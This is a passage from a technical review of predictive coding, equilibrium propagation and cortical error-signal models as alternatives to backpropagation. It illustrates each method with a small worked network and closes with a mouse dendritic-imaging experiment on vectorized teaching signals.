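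In the chain, the forward pass gives a hidden value of 0.5 and an output of 1. Fixing the output at 2 creates an output error of 1. With a settling step size of 0.1, the hidden value rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and eventually settles at 0.9. The hidden error is then 0.4 and the output error is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Backpropagation, with the sign reversed, gives 2 for the hidden error and 1 for the output error. At a learning rate of 0.1, predictive coding raises the first weight by 0.04 and the second by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018. Together, these changes bring the output to about 1.09.

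When a hidden value stops changing, the two terms in the third step cancel:

εⱼ = f′(vⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ εₖ

This has the same form as backpropagation's equation for a hidden unit, and in the chain the hidden error is twice the output error under both methods. But backpropagation uses the values from the forward pass, whereas predictive coding uses the settled values. By the time the chain settles, the change in the hidden unit's value has removed four fifths of the output error.

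The weight change is local, since it multiplies an error at one end of the connection by an activity at the other. Settling is harder to make local, because the errors travel back through the forward weights. Whittington and Bogacz give each forward connection a return connection and apply the same Hebbian change to both. Because their rule lacks the weight decay of the Kolen-Pollack rule, the two weights stay equal only if they start equal. The circuit also needs an error node paired with each value node.

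They tested the method on handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 600 units and 20 settling steps per example. It misclassified 1.7% to 1.8% of the validation images, the same as a network trained with backpropagation.

### Three ways to match backpropagation

Whittington and Bogacz showed that predictive coding and backpropagation agree when the output error has only a weak influence on the rest of the network. They divide this error by a variance, which represents how noisy the desired output is assumed to be. With a variance of 100, the chain's hidden value settles at about 0.519, barely above its starting point. The errors are 0.0192 and 0.0096, and a learning rate 100 times larger makes them equivalent to 1.92 and 0.96. As the variance grows, these scaled errors approach 2 and 1. Whittington and Bogacz acknowledge that learning from such small errors is less plausible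 in a brain. Good results on digits also didn't require them, since a variance of 1 did about as well.

Another way is to freeze the predictions. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, extended the match from layered networks to any calculation built from differentiable steps. Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, explains that their algorithm holds every prediction at its value from the forward pass while the network settles. In the chain, the prediction for the output stays at 1 however far the hidden value moves, so the output error stays at exactly 1. The hidden value rises to 2.5, where its own error is exactly 2 × 1 = 2.

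The weight change must also use the frozen activities. With the frozen value of 0.5, the second weight should rise by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, as under backpropagation. Using the settled value of 2.5 instead would raise it by 0.25.

Millidge and colleagues used predictive coding to train convolutional networks on three image datasets, and recurrent networks on names and the works of Shakespeare. The networks' accuracy was nearly indistinguishable from that of networks trained with backpropagation. Each example took 100 to 200 settling steps, and each step required about as much computation as a backward pass.

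The last way, which Yuhang Song and others published in 2020, depends on when each weight changes. If the chain's settling steps have size 1, the hidden value jumps from 0.5 to 2.5 in one step. The second weight must change just before the jump, when the output error is 1 and the hidden value is still 0.5. The first weight must change just after it, when the hidden error is 2. The second weight then changes by 0.05 and the first by 0.2, exactly as in backpropagation, provided the jump uses the old value of the second weight. If the first weight changed a step later, its change would no longer match, because the hidden value would have swung to −5.5. In a deeper network, the correct moment differs from layer to layer.

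Sources differ on whether exact timing also requires frozen predictions. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, reports that it doesn't, and the chain supports this. Rosenbaum describes the result as relying on frozen predictions.

| Method | Hidden error | Output error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, fully settled | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Variance of 100, with a larger learning rate to compensate | 1.92 | 0.96 |
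| Frozen predictions | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly timed weight changes | 2 | 1 |
| Backpropagation, with the sign reversed | 2 | 1 |

### What the match assumes

Rosenbaum shows that predictive coding without these modifications doesn't generally compute the gradient. The settled errors would equal backpropagation's if every settled value matched its forward value, but then every hidden error would be zero, leaving nothing to learn. When Rosenbaum trained a five-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits, the weight changes in the first two layers differed substantially from the gradient, even after many settling steps. Accuracy was still close to backpropagation's.

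Freezing the predictions restores the gradient, but Rosenbaum finds no basis for doing so in the theory behind predictive coding, which derives the settling rule from statistical inference. With settling steps of size 1, each error changes only once, when the correct value arrives from the next layer. Rosenbaum calls this version "just backpropagation with extra steps" and points out that any circuit that could run it could run backpropagation directly. The table gives the training times Rosenbaum measured.

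| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 8 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Predictive coding, unmodified | 31 seconds | did not converge |
| Frozen predictions, steps of 0.1 | 29 seconds | 848 seconds |
| Frozen predictions, steps of 1 | 13 seconds | 300 seconds |

The match is therefore of little practical use. On an ordinary computer, it produces the same result as backpropagation, but more slowly. In a brain, frozen predictions would require each unit to remember its forward activity, as backpropagation also requires, and exact timing would require a clock. Weak influence avoids both requirements, but the neurons would have to learn from signals so small that noise could easily obscure them.

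Rosenbaum also questions the common description of prediction errors as "surprise". In a large network trained on photographs, the errors for a picture of a triceratops were largest on the animal itself, even though the network had labelled it correctly. These errors approximate gradients, and a gradient is large wherever a small change would affect the loss, even if nothing there is unexpected. Rosenbaum looked at only a few pictures, but the point matters for anyone searching the brain for error signals.

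### Prospective configuration

By 2024 some of the same researchers had stopped trying to match backpropagation. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) describe the networks in the earlier proofs as set up in an "unnatural" way, with either an extremely weak or an extremely brief teaching signal. They argue that fully settled networks learn better than backpropagation in many of the situations animals face. In what they call prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activities it should have after learning, and the weights then change to make those activities permanent.

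The main example in "Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation" is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell. But both expectations depend on the same hidden units, so correcting one can damage the other.

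The chain can represent the bear if its hidden unit feeds a second output, also with a weight of 2. The two outputs, sound and smell, both start at 1, and their desired values are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Under backpropagation, the smell's error is zero, so its weight doesn't change, but the sound's error lowers the first weight from 0.5 to 0.3. The sound falls to 0.585, and the smell also falls, to 0.6.

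Under predictive coding, the hidden value settles at about 0.28, where the network would predict too little smell. This produces a positive error of 0.44 at the smell output, and the weight to that output rises to compensate. After one update, the sound output is 0.948 and the smell output is 0.961. Both changes are smaller than under backpropagation because the errors are smaller, so only the directions of the changes can be compared fairly.

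Song and colleagues use a measure they call target alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the outputs should move and the direction in which they do move. It is 1 if an update moves the outputs straight toward the target. In the example it is 0.72 for backpropagation and 0.80 for predictive coding, so both rules leave some interference.

In randomly generated networks, backpropagation's target alignment fell as layers were added, because it calculates each weight's change as if the other weights would stay the same. Prospective configuration's alignment stayed much higher, and the difference grew with depth. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to a close link with target propagation, which has an alignment of exactly 1 under certain conditions. They also trained a 15-layer network to classify images, and its test error fell faster with prospective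 configuration. The gap between the methods was wider in deeper networks. Each method used its best learning rate, so a poor setting for backpropagation doesn't explain the result.

The same reasoning suggests that prospective configuration has an advantage when examples are scarce. Backpropagation normally averages its weight changes over a batch of examples, so side effects in different directions partly cancel, but an animal has to learn from each experience as it comes. Song and colleagues therefore varied the number of examples per update and measured the average test error during training. They report that prospective configuration did better than backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, and when there were few training examples in total. They also report similar advantages in tasks that change over time, in learning several tasks in turn and in learning from rewards.

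These are good reasons to study settled networks for their own sake, but the comparisons count only weight updates, and each of prospective configuration's updates may take many rounds of computation to settle. Averaging results over the whole of training can also favour a method that improves quickly at first but ends up no more accurate. The advantage matters most where data are scarce and settling takes little time and energy, which may be true of brains but isn't true of image classifiers on ordinary processors.

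### Equilibrium propagation

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017. It applies to any system that settles by reducing an energy E, and it obtains the gradient by comparing two settled states. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, set out the procedure:

1. In the free phase, fix the input and let the system settle. Its output is the network's answer.
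2. In the nudged phase, add a small multiple β of the loss C to the energy, so that the total is F = E + βC. This pulls the output slightly towards the desired value. Let the system settle again.
3. For each weight, find how fast F would change with that weight in each settled state. Subtract the free-phase rate from the nudged-phase rate and divide by β.

As β shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the exact gradient of the loss. The nudge spreads through the same interactions that produced the answer, so no separate error signal travels through the system. Each connection's update depends on the difference in its local activity between the two phases.

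When the chain uses predictive coding's energy, the hidden value in the free phase is 0.5, the output is 1 and both errors are zero. In the nudged phase, the output can move, and the loss pulls it towards 2. The errors settle at 2β/(1 + 5β) for the hidden unit and β/(1 + 5β) for the output.

| Nudge β | Hidden error ÷ β | Output error ÷ β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
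| 0.001 | 1.99 | 0.995 |

A weak nudge therefore gives the same values as backpropagation, 2 and 1. An extremely strong nudge has the same effect as fixing the output at 2, which gives errors of 0.4 and 0.2 without the division. Changing β moves the network between backpropagation, at the weak end, and ordinary predictive coding, at the strong end.

Nudging in both directions improves the estimate. Half the difference between the errors at β = 0.01 and those at β = −0.01, divided by 0.01, gives 2.005 and 1.0025. These are off by about 0.25%, compared with 5% for a single nudge. Scellier and Bengio found that choosing the sign of the nudge at random for each example worked better than always nudging towards the answer, and later researchers introduced the two-sided version.

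### The original energy and contrastive Hebbian learning

Scellier and Bengio's original paper used the energy of a continuous Hopfield network, whose connections run in both directions, so activity flows back from later layers even when the network is only producing an answer. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (2025) gives the settling rule for the layered form. Each layer sums two inputs and applies the activation function to the result. One input comes from the previous layer through the forward weights, and the other comes from the next layer through the transpose of that next layer's weights.

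Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, write out a general Hopfield energy. For every connected pair of units it contains the term −wⱼᵢ aⱼ aᵢ, which depends on the weight in the simplest possible way. The weight change is therefore

Δwⱼᵢ = (η/β) × [(aⱼ aᵢ in the nudged phase) − (aⱼ aᵢ in the free phase)]

Equilibrium propagation combines a Hebbian weight change in the nudged phase with a reversed Hebbian change in the free phase. Contrastive Hebbian learning, an older method, uses the same difference between phases but fixes the output at its desired value in the second phase. Kerjan and colleagues explain that fixing the output doesn't generally make the weights follow the gradient of a chosen loss. Equilibrium propagation approximately follows the gradient when the nudge is weak, and it lets the designer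 choose the loss.

The rule uses only the activities of the two joined units, but the connections between them must have the same strength in both directions. Montanari and colleagues prove that the energy can then never rise, but without this symmetry an energy may not exist. They add that a network can't be symmetric if some of its neurons only excite and the rest only inhibit. Equilibrium propagation on a Hopfield network therefore has a form of the weight transport problem, because its wiring must be symmetric. The method also isn't local in phase, and each connection has to store the free-phase activities to compare them with the nudged ones.

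Hopfield networks can also fail to settle. The chain would not settle under this energy, because any change in its hidden unit doubles on the way to the output and doubles again on the way back. In practice, activation functions that limit the units' activity prevent this runaway growth.

Predictive coding's energy avoids some of these difficulties. Its free phase is an ordinary forward pass that ends with all the errors at zero. With a one-sided nudge, each connection therefore needs only its error and activity from the nudged phase. The errors still travel back through the forward weights.

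### ImageNet, at a price

Until 2026, nobody had trained either kind of network on full-size ImageNet. The best results for equilibrium propagation were on a version with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and those for predictive coding were on Tiny ImageNet. Kerjan and colleagues combined predictive coding's energy with equilibrium propagation's weak nudges and trained a ten-layer convolutional network on the full images. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the network's first guess was wrong, and the percentage for which the right answer was not among its top five guesses. All three runs used a single graphics processor.

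| Method | First guess wrong | Not in top five | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 32.35 | 12.20 | 36 hours |
| Equilibrium propagation, one nudge of random sign | 34.73 | 14.02 | 10 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, nudges in both directions | 33.81 | 13.23 | 18 days |

On smaller tasks, there was no clear gap between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation. A five-layer network misclassified 7.8% of CIFAR-10 images with the former and 8.0% with the latter. On the shrunken ImageNet, the loss mattered far more than the learning method. With either method, the error was about 71% with a squared-error loss and 60% with the loss that classifiers normally use. This helps explain why earlier predictive coding networks did poorly on harder tasks, since they usually fixed the output at the desired value, which leaves no choice of loss. In the same tests, fixing or partly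 fixing the output worked as well as nudging on CIFAR-100 but clearly worse on the shrunken ImageNet.

The ImageNet result shows that small errors in the gradient need not build up and ruin training in a ten-layer network. It is less informative about whether a physical system could learn this way. The ten-layer network settled in ten rounds, and in each round the even-numbered layers changed before the odd-numbered ones. When all the layers of the five-layer network changed together, training worked poorly. The ten-layer network's total energy also often rose during the nudged phase. A computer can reach a higher-energy state by applying the update formula repeatedly, but a system that only loses energy could not get there from the free state. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether hardware could settle this way efficiently.

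### Very deep networks

Ten layers is still shallow by the standards of networks trained with backpropagation. Predictive coding has trouble with depth because the error signal is initially very weak in layers far from the output. If every weight is 1 and the settling steps have size 0.1, the first layer back from the output initially receives a tenth of the output error, the next a hundredth, and the tenth a ten-billionth. More settling strengthens the signal, but slowly, and rounding errors can erase it.

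Three papers from 2025 dealt with parts of this problem, according to Kerjan and colleagues. Innocenti and colleagues rescaled the energy and trained networks with up to 128 layers, though only on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Qi and colleagues varied the size of the settling steps and adjusted the weight updates. Their best network's first guess was wrong for 44.7% of Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 58.9% for an earlier predictive coding network. Goemaere and colleagues let the errors settle instead of the values, and sped up simulations more than a hundredfold. Their method is useful for simulation but not as a local rule, because it uses backpropagation to settle the errors.

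*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) presents a theory of when fully settled networks come close to backpropagation without any of the special conditions. It starts from a formula for linear networks with one output. After settling, the energy equals the ordinary loss divided by a number that depends on the weights. For the chain, that number is 1 plus the square of the second weight, or 5. The loss is 0.5, so the formula gives an energy of 0.1, which matches half the sum of 0.4² and 0.2².

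Widening the network brings this number closer to 1. Suppose 100 identical hidden units replace the chain's single one, each with an output weight of 0.02, so that the output is still 1. The number is then 1 + 100 × 0.02² = 1.04. The settled output error is 0.96 and each hidden error is 0.0192, compared with 1 and 0.02 under backpropagation. Each hidden unit moves only a little to correct the output, so the settled values stay near their forward values. The errors match backpropagation's as closely as they do with a variance of 100, but the output error stays large.

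Innocenti and colleagues prove that in suitably scaled linear networks, the relative difference between the two gradients shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. The gradients also agreed closely in their experiments on nonlinear networks much wider than they were deep, including convolutional networks on ImageNet and small transformers. However, they trained each network for only 100 steps, so these experiments don't show how well fully trained networks would perform.

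The agreement also depends on letting the network settle, which took up to 100,000 steps in the deepest models. On a graphics processor, predictive coding is about as fast as backpropagation only when the number of settling steps is close to the number of layers. Earlier studies used about that many steps on simple tasks without losing accuracy, but their networks hadn't fully settled, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them.

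The theory also limits the case for prospective configuration, which rests on settled networks learning differently from backpropagation. In wide, well-scaled networks, that difference disappears. Innocenti and colleagues single out one advantage that earlier work showed, a faster escape from flat regions where gradient descent nearly stalls. This advantage appears in networks that are deeper than they are wide, but training such networks becomes unstable as they grow. They leave open whether another way of scaling the weights would keep large networks stable and still let them learn differently.

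## Error signals in cortical neurons: circuit models and the mouse experiment

In the predictive coding circuit, every unit needs an error node beside its value node. Cortex might not need a second cell for this, because its main type of excitatory cell, the pyramidal neuron, receives input in two places. A neuron receives most of its input on branches called dendrites. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around the cell body and one long apical dendrite that climbs towards the surface of the brain and ends in a tuft. Cortex has six layers of cells, numbered from the surface down. All six lie within a single area, whereas a layer of an artificial network corresponds more closely to a whole area, such as one stage of visual processing. Shai, Anastassiou and colleagues (2015), in *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, note that layer 5 pyramidal neurons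 are the only cortical cells with dendrites in all six layers.

The two sets of dendrites tend to receive different information. In primary sensory areas, signals from the senses arrive mainly at the basal dendrites, and feedback from higher areas arrives at the apical tuft, as Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) explain in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*. The tuft is so far from the cell body that its voltage has little direct effect there. But strong apical input can open calcium channels along the shaft and set off a plateau potential, a prolonged rise in voltage that can make the cell fire a burst of spikes. Plateau potentials can also change the strength of the neuron's synapses in living animals. A neuron might therefore represent its activity at the basal end and its error at the apical end, and combine the two only during learning.

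The separation is only partial. Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, imaged these cells in the visual cortex of awake mice and found that signals in the tuft were highly coupled to those in the cell body. Any theory that puts errors in the apical dendrite has to explain how they remain distinguishable despite this coupling.

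### Errors in the apical dendrite

Guerguiev and colleagues simulated a network with 784 input neurons, 500 hidden neurons and 10 output neurons that classified handwritten digits. Each hidden neuron had a cell body, a basal compartment that received the image, and an apical compartment that received feedback from the output neurons. In the first simulations, the apical compartment had no effect on the cell body, so feedback could not disturb the forward signal.

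The network processes each image in two phases. The output neurons first respond to the image alone, and then a teaching signal pushes them towards the right answer. At the end of each phase, every hidden neuron turns its average apical voltage into a plateau potential, and the difference between the two plateaus serves as its error signal. In the chain, suppose the output feeds back to the hidden unit's apical compartment with a weight of 0.3. The apical voltage is 0.3 when the output is 1, and 0.6 when the teaching signal holds the output at 2. The difference is 0.3, the same correction that feedback alignment gives with that return weight. (This leaves out the curve that converts voltages into plateaus.)

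Guerguiev and colleagues also used random feedback weights, and their network classified digits better than a single-layer network. The dendrites made a separate error pathway unnecessary, but learning still required two phases, and each neuron had to store its first plateau until the second arrived.

Sacramento and colleagues published a model in 2018 that has no phases. As Max and colleagues describe it, local inhibitory cells called interneurons learn to copy the activity of neurons in the next area, and they inhibit the apical dendrites that receive feedback from those neurons. This inhibition cancels the feedback when the copy is accurate. If a teaching signal changes the activity of the next area, the feedback that remains uncancelled is the error.

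With a feedback weight of 2, the chain's output of 1 adds 2 to the hidden unit's apical voltage, and an interneuron that has learned to predict that output subtracts 2. If a teaching signal raises the output to 1.1, the feedback rises to 2.2 while the inhibition stays at 2. The remaining 0.2 is the forward weight times the change in the output, as backpropagation requires. If the inhibitory weight is −1.9 instead of −2, a mismatch of 5%, the dendrite registers an error of 0.1 when there is none, and 0.3 when the error should be 0.2, which is 50% too large.

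Max and colleagues think an exact copy is unlikely, because real interneurons combine input from many cells, sometimes nonlinearly. They also question the 2018 model's best-known success, in which a three-area network learned to classify handwritten digits. A network without the first area can classify them equally well, so the result doesn't show that useful errors reached that area.

### Bursts as a teaching signal

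A neuron that sends activity forward and errors backward must use the same axon for both. Quanta Magazine's *Neuron Bursts Can Mimic Famous AI Learning Strategy* describes a model in which bursts of spikes act as the teaching signal. In the version Payeur and colleagues published in 2021, basal input determines how often a neuron responds, and apical input determines how many of those responses are bursts instead of single spikes. The axon can carry both signals because synapses that weaken with repeated use transmit mainly the number of responses, while synapses that strengthen with use transmit mainly the bursts.

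A recently active synapse strengthens if its neuron produces more bursts than usual and weakens if it produces fewer. Suppose a neuron responds 10 times a second and 2 of those responses are normally bursts. If feedback raises the number of bursts to 4, the active incoming synapses strengthen, and if it lowers the number to 1, they weaken. Comparing bursts with their usual rate allows the error to be positive or negative, even though a count of bursts can't be negative. The neuron therefore has to keep a running average of its burst rate that is accurate enough for small errors to show.

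Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, extend burst-dependent learning to a hierarchy of areas and report that it learns complex image recognition and reward tasks while the network is running. In their theory, feedback acts through particular cell types that set the balance of excitation and inhibition in the dendrite. They predict that interneurons limit the number of independent directions in the error feedback, and offer this as a reason for the gradual change in interneuron density across cortex. That limit could matter a great deal, since Boeshertz and colleagues traced the failure of deep feedback alignment to updates that covered too few directions.

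### Separate neurons for the errors

Guerguiev and colleagues had two objections to a separate pathway for errors. First, every hidden neuron would need its own partner to deliver its error, and nobody had found such pairs in the neocortex. Second, a neuron could encode an error's sign by firing above or below a baseline rate, but as learning succeeds and errors shrink, random variation in firing would be increasingly likely to flip the sign and weaken a synapse that should strengthen.

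Max and colleagues propose a model in which pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 carry errors, and separate cells in layer 5 carry the representations that the network computes with. They assign errors to layers 2 and 3 because experimenters have recorded what look like error responses there. Pyramidal neurons in these layers respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in visual, motor and auditory areas. Max and colleagues also cite the strong connections from layers 2 and 3 to layer 5, and they started from measurements in macaque visual cortex when setting the strengths of the model's connections between areas.

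A layer 5 cell in the model adds its two inputs. Its voltage is a weighted mixture of the input from other areas and the error from nearby error cells, and the change to an incoming weight is

Δw ∝ (actual voltage − voltage expected from the forward input alone) × incoming activity

An error cell instead takes the weighted sum of errors from error cells in other areas and multiplies it by the slope of the local representation cells' activation function. Bengio and colleagues had objected that a neighbouring cell could not easily obtain this slope. Max and colleagues suggest that it can be estimated from noise. If random changes of 0.01 in a neuron's voltage change its firing rate by 0.005, the slope at that point is 0.5. A dendrite that filters out slow signals and averages the size of the fast fluctuations would obtain a number proportional to the slope.

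The model's error cells don't need exact partners, because each connects to all the representation cells in its area, with a preference for some of them. In one task with 1,000 representation cells, 500 error cells worked about as well as 1,000. This answers the pairing objection, at least in simulation. The sign objection remains, because the model's error cells can send negative numbers and real neurons can't. This problem seems serious. Random differences among the representation cells hardly affected learning in the model, but even small shifts in the error cells' baseline ruined it by changing the signs of the errors.

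To compare the two designs, Max and colleagues trained networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks of the same shape. The smallest had two inputs and one output, and the largest had six layers that shrank from 32 neurons to one. The separate-neuron model performed about as well as backpropagation on every task. The Sacramento model and a related one by Mikulasch and colleagues did worse when errors had to cross more than two areas. The largest task provides little evidence, because even backpropagation could not fully solve it and did just as well when only the last three areas learned.

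This comparison may have put the dendritic models at a disadvantage. In the simulations of the Sacramento model, the feedback weights were noisy copies of the forward weights, but the inhibitory weights that had to cancel the feedback were set from the forward weights without the noise. By this description, cancellation could not have been exact even with perfect interneurons. Max and colleagues identify imperfect inhibition as the cause of the Mikulasch model's poor results, so a version that learned to match its inhibition to its actual feedback might do better. Their own model also used noisy copies of the forward weights for feedback, in place of a learning process that would have taken too long to simulate.

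### Errors as changes in activity

If neurons express errors through changes in their ordinary activity, neither design is necessary. In 2020, Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that feedback pushes neurons in earlier layers towards activity that would give a better output, and that synapses learn from the resulting change in activity. Target propagation and equilibrium propagation both fit this description.

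A short derivation shows how such a difference can equal backpropagation's error signal. After the forward pass, the output moves a small distance towards its desired value, in proportion to the error, and the change travels back through connections with the same weights as the forward ones. Each hidden unit receives a small extra input, and its activity changes by that input times the slope of its activation function. In the chain, moving the output by 0.01 changes the hidden activity by 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Dividing this by 0.01 gives 2, which is backpropagation's value with the sign reversed. The same step can be repeated for earlier layers.

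Lillicrap and colleagues also assume that the feedback can perfectly reconstruct the hidden activity when nothing has moved the output. In a linear network, feedback through the forward weights can't do this unless those weights only rotate or reflect the signal. In the chain, for example, the feedback turns an output of 1 into 2, but the hidden activity is 0.5. Comparing the feedback before and after the output moves avoids this problem, since 2.02 − 2 is still 0.02, but the neuron then has to remember the earlier value.

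In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), Randall O'Reilly argues that cortex already has a way to make this comparison. In his account, cortex first predicts what will happen next and then receives the outcome, and each synapse learns from the change in activity between the two. The rule is contrastive Hebbian learning, with the prediction as its first phase and the outcome as its second. The phases come from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with cortex. Many fairly weak connections from higher areas give the pulvinar a prediction. Layer 5 cells in lower areas fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and their few very strong connections to the pulvinar then overwrite the prediction with the outcome. If he is right, the brain has the phase signal whose existence Whittington and Bogacz were unsure of.

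O'Reilly also suggests how a synapse could measure the change without storing the prediction. Two enzymes respond to the same calcium signal, one promoting stronger synapses and the other weaker ones. If the first responds faster, it will mostly reflect the outcome while the slower one still reflects the prediction. The difference between them indicates whether activity has risen or fallen.

In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) used slices of mouse hippocampus to test the prediction about rising and falling activity. They stimulated the incoming fibres and the receiving cell together for 200 milliseconds, at a low or high level in each half. They repeated the pattern ten times and measured the strength of the synapses half an hour later.

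| Activity in the two halves | Cells | Strength relative to the start (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 12 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High, then low | 18 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low throughout | 12 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High throughout | 11 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

A simple Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening when activity is high throughout, and the same result for rising and falling activity, but neither prediction held. The evidence for a difference between rising and falling activity is much stronger than for a difference between rising and steady activity, where the gap is about 0.3 and the errors are large.

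The experiment supports one part of O'Reilly's theory, but in the hippocampus rather than the neocortex. Jang and colleagues always changed the sending and receiving cells together, so the results don't show how a synapse responds when only the receiving cell's activity changes, as in the derivation above. They also didn't test whether the two enzymes work at different speeds. And a synapse that responds to change can follow an error gradient only if the changes reaching it carry the right information. The evidence so far falls well short of O'Reilly's claim that the theory is the only one that accounts for learning at the level of computation, circuits and chemistry.

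O'Reilly also rejects separate error neurons, because cells in all layers of cortex connect so widely that prediction, outcome and error signals would be hard to keep apart. The mismatch responses that Max and colleagues cite don't settle whether such neurons exist, because a cell that reacts to surprise may be passing an error to its neighbours, or its activity may simply be changing as an unexpected stimulus arrives. *Change detection in the primate auditory cortex* describes feedback of prediction errors from a higher auditory area in marmosets, but leaves open whether this feedback changes any synapses, so its role in learning is uncertain.

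### Giving neurons a known role

To recognise a teaching signal, an experimenter needs to know how each neuron's activity should change, which is normally impossible to know. In an account from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Valerio Francioni gives the example of someone learning the piano. Recordings could show that brain activity changes as the person improves, but not which neurons should become more active to make the playing better.

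Francioni and colleagues at MIT got around the problem by assigning each neuron's role in the task themselves. *Nature* published their study in February 2026. In the January 2025 version, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers chose eight or ten layer 5 pyramidal neurons with clear signals in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. They divided these neurons at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−, which were intermixed in the tissue. The difference between the groups' average activities set the angle of a striped pattern on a screen, with P+ activity rotating it towards a target angle and P− activity rotating it away.

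In each trial, a mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water. At the start, the team set the target so that ordinary activity would reach it in about half the trials. Six mice trained for 14 days, and their success rate averaged 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the last six. The P+ neurons kept roughly their original level of activity while the P− neurons became less active, a difference the mice could not have produced by raising or lowering activity in the whole area.

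The team used a microscope to image a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium enters a cell. They imaged each apical dendrite at two depths, about 15 times a second. They used a point near the cell body to estimate the cell body's activity and a point just below the tuft to measure the dendritic signal. Activity at the two points nearly always rose together, so the raw dendritic signal mostly matched the cell body's activity.

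To separate the dendrite's response from the cell body's, the team plotted the size of each dendritic event against the size of the matching event near the cell body and drew the best-fitting line. A dendritic event's distance above or below the line, called the residual, shows how much larger or smaller it was than usual for that much activity in the cell. If an event of size 10 near the cell body normally comes with one of size 6 in the dendrite, a dendritic event of size 7 has a residual of +1. Because the line already accounts for the size of the cell body's response, the residual doesn't rise or fall with it.

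### What the dendrites received

A single broadcast error would affect the dendrites of both groups in the same way, whereas a vectorized signal should affect them in opposite ways, because the same change in activity helps in one group and harms in the other. The team divided the task into two-second windows and sorted them by whether the pattern was moving towards or away from the target. The table gives the average residuals, in standard deviations.

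| | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The dendrites of P+ neurons responded more strongly when the error was falling, and those of P− neurons when it was rising. All six mice showed this pattern, and it remained when the team considered only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of window. The effect was small, 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. In the two seconds before a trial ended, residuals from the whole imaged population also predicted whether it would succeed, with 57% accuracy. After the outcome, they separated rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy.

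To test whether mice need these signals to learn, Francioni and colleagues used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light. In a second set of mice, they used light to activate layer 1 interneurons that inhibit apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− dendrites disappeared, and the mice did not learn. Their success rate averaged 51% in the early sessions and 56% in the later ones, neither reliably different from chance.

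This is the first direct evidence that cortical neurons receive signals suited to their individual roles in a task. The optogenetic result is weaker evidence that those signals cause learning, because the light also cut the rate of activity events in layer 5 neurons to about a fifth of normal. The team measured a new baseline with the light on, so the target was no harder to reach at the start, but neurons that are much less active may learn less for other reasons. A more precise test would remove the differences between dendrites without changing the cells' overall activity.

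### Is it a gradient?

The task is simple enough to work out what backpropagation would send. Let D be the average activity of the P+ neurons minus that of the P− neurons, T the target for D, and n the number of neurons in each group. With half the squared error as the loss, the desired change in each neuron's activity is in proportion to

+(T − D)/n for a P+ neuron, and −(T − D)/n for a P− neuron

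The opposite signs match the experiment. But as long as D is below the target, this signal always pushes P+ neurons up, whether the error is rising or falling. In the mice, the signal depended on the direction of change. Francioni and colleagues report that the residuals followed the error's rate of change rather than the error itself, which differs from standard backpropagation.

A simpler possible explanation is that apical input helps to drive the cells. Extra input to P+ neurons would then make the error fall, and extra input to P− neurons would make it rise, so all four entries in the table would have the same pattern even if the input carried no teaching signal. The controls for cell-body activity count against the most direct version of this explanation, but not every version, and Francioni and colleagues leave open how far the signals reflect current processing instead of instructions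 for changing synapses. *Apical amplification* argues more generally that cortex uses apical input primarily to amplify relevant signals as they pass through, whereas backpropagation uses its backward signals only for learning.

The source of the signals is also unknown. They could come from higher areas, from chemicals such as dopamine, or from circuits within the retrosplenial cortex. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so the experiment didn't require credit to pass from one cortical area to another, which is the hardest part of backpropagation. Finding error signals in layer 5 dendrites doesn't decide between the circuit models, because both kinds predict them. In the model of Max and colleagues, error cells in layers 2 and 3 send their output to a dendritic compartment of layer 5 cells.

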